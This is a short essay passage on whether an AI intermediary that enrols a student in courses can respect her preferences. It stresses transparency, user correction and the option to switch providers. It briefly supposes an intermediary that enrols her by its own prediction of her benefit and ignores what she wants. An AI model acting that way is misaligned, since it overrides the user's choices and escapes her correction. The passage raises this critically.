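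The objection is serious, but how serious depends on whether users can correct a bad judgement. A student who cares more about reading novels than about conversation can do so if she can see why the intermediary paid the course, tell it what she prefers, and switch to another intermediary if it doesn't adjust. If it simply enrols her in whatever it predicts will benefit her most, it may never learn that she wanted to read.
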